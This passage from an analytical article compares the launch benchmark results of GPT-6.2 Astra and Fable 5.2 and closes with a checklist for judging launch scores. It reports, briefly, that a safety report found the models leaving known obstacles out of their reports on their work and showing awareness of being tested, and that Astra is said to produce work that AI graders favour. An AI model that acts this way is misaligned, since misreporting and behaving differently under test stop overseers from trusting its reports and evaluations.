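About a week later, the research firm SemiAnalysis published results from GDPx, its benchmark of 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. If every task counted equally and was marked right or wrong, the gap would be six tasks. Astra might, for example, have solved 20 tasks that Fable failed, and Fable 14 that Astra failed. Two equally good models would split those 34 tasks at least that unevenly about four times in ten.

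Much of the lead may also come from one field. On the alignment tasks, which test whether a model behaves as its users would want, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3%. If the 11 fields counted equally, this gap would account for 2.6 points of Astra's 2.9-point overall lead. SemiAnalysis tried leaving out alignment, cybersecurity and biology, where safety filters sometimes block the models, and giving partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI still came first, which makes the result more convincing.

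By then, according to Mowshowitz, most user feedback was negative. Kan and colleagues thought that people on social media were judging how pleasant the models were and rarely gave them problems hard enough to show the difference. That may be true of many users, but Astra also did badly on Epoch's tasks, which were hard professional work. Mowshowitz's explanation was that Astra solves very hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, and is good at producing work that an AI grader will like. If so, tests with AI graders would overrate it. People preferred its 3D scenes to Fable's, though, so human graders don't always rank it lower.

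OpenAI's own safety report gives some support to the complaints. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, and none of the safeguards described so far prevents that.

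After a week, a reader could therefore be more confident that Astra was very capable on hard, clearly defined problems and needed careful instructions and checking. Whether Astra or Fable did better still depended on the task.

Two weeks after the launch, EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that the model had succeeded in all 12 attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network attack. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can hack, but it doesn't indicate progress since GPT-6 Astra, which completed 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. Twelve successes out of 12 are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

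GPT-6.2 Astra's first month ends on 17 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the model's first month. During GPT-6 Astra's first month, Artificial Analysis revised its index several times and OpenAI released a much cheaper model that was nearly as good. After a month, a reader can check whether the rankings still hold after any changes to the tests, whether OpenAI has fixed the behaviour that users disliked, and whether a cheaper model now does the same work. More employers may also have graded the model on their own tasks by then, which would help show whether Epoch's result was unusual.

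### Questions to ask about a launch score

These questions are in rough order of how much the answers changed the conclusions about the launches discussed so far:

1. **Did all the models take the test under the same conditions?** Changing the harness moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points. On the standard one, it was behind Fable 5.2.
2. **Can customers use the model that took the test?** The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released ranked 30 places below the version it had advertised, and the released o3 scored about 15 points less on FrontierMath than the preview.
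3. **Is the test like the work you need done?** Two models that were level on Epoch's index were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.
4. **How much effort and money did the score take?** GPT-6 Astra gained 14 points on the Intelligence Index between its lowest and highest settings, at more than four times the cost.
5. **Who chose the tests, and what did they leave out?** New tests and weights turned GPT-6 Astra's tie with its predecessor into a 6-point lead.
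6. **Is the lead larger than the margin of error?** GPT-5's claimed record on SWE-bench Verified was a lead of 0.4 points, with 23 tasks missing.
7. **Who paid for the test, and who has seen the answers?** This comes last only because nobody has proved that a developer trained on the answers in any of these launches. If somebody did prove it, the score would be worthless and the other six questions wouldn't matter.
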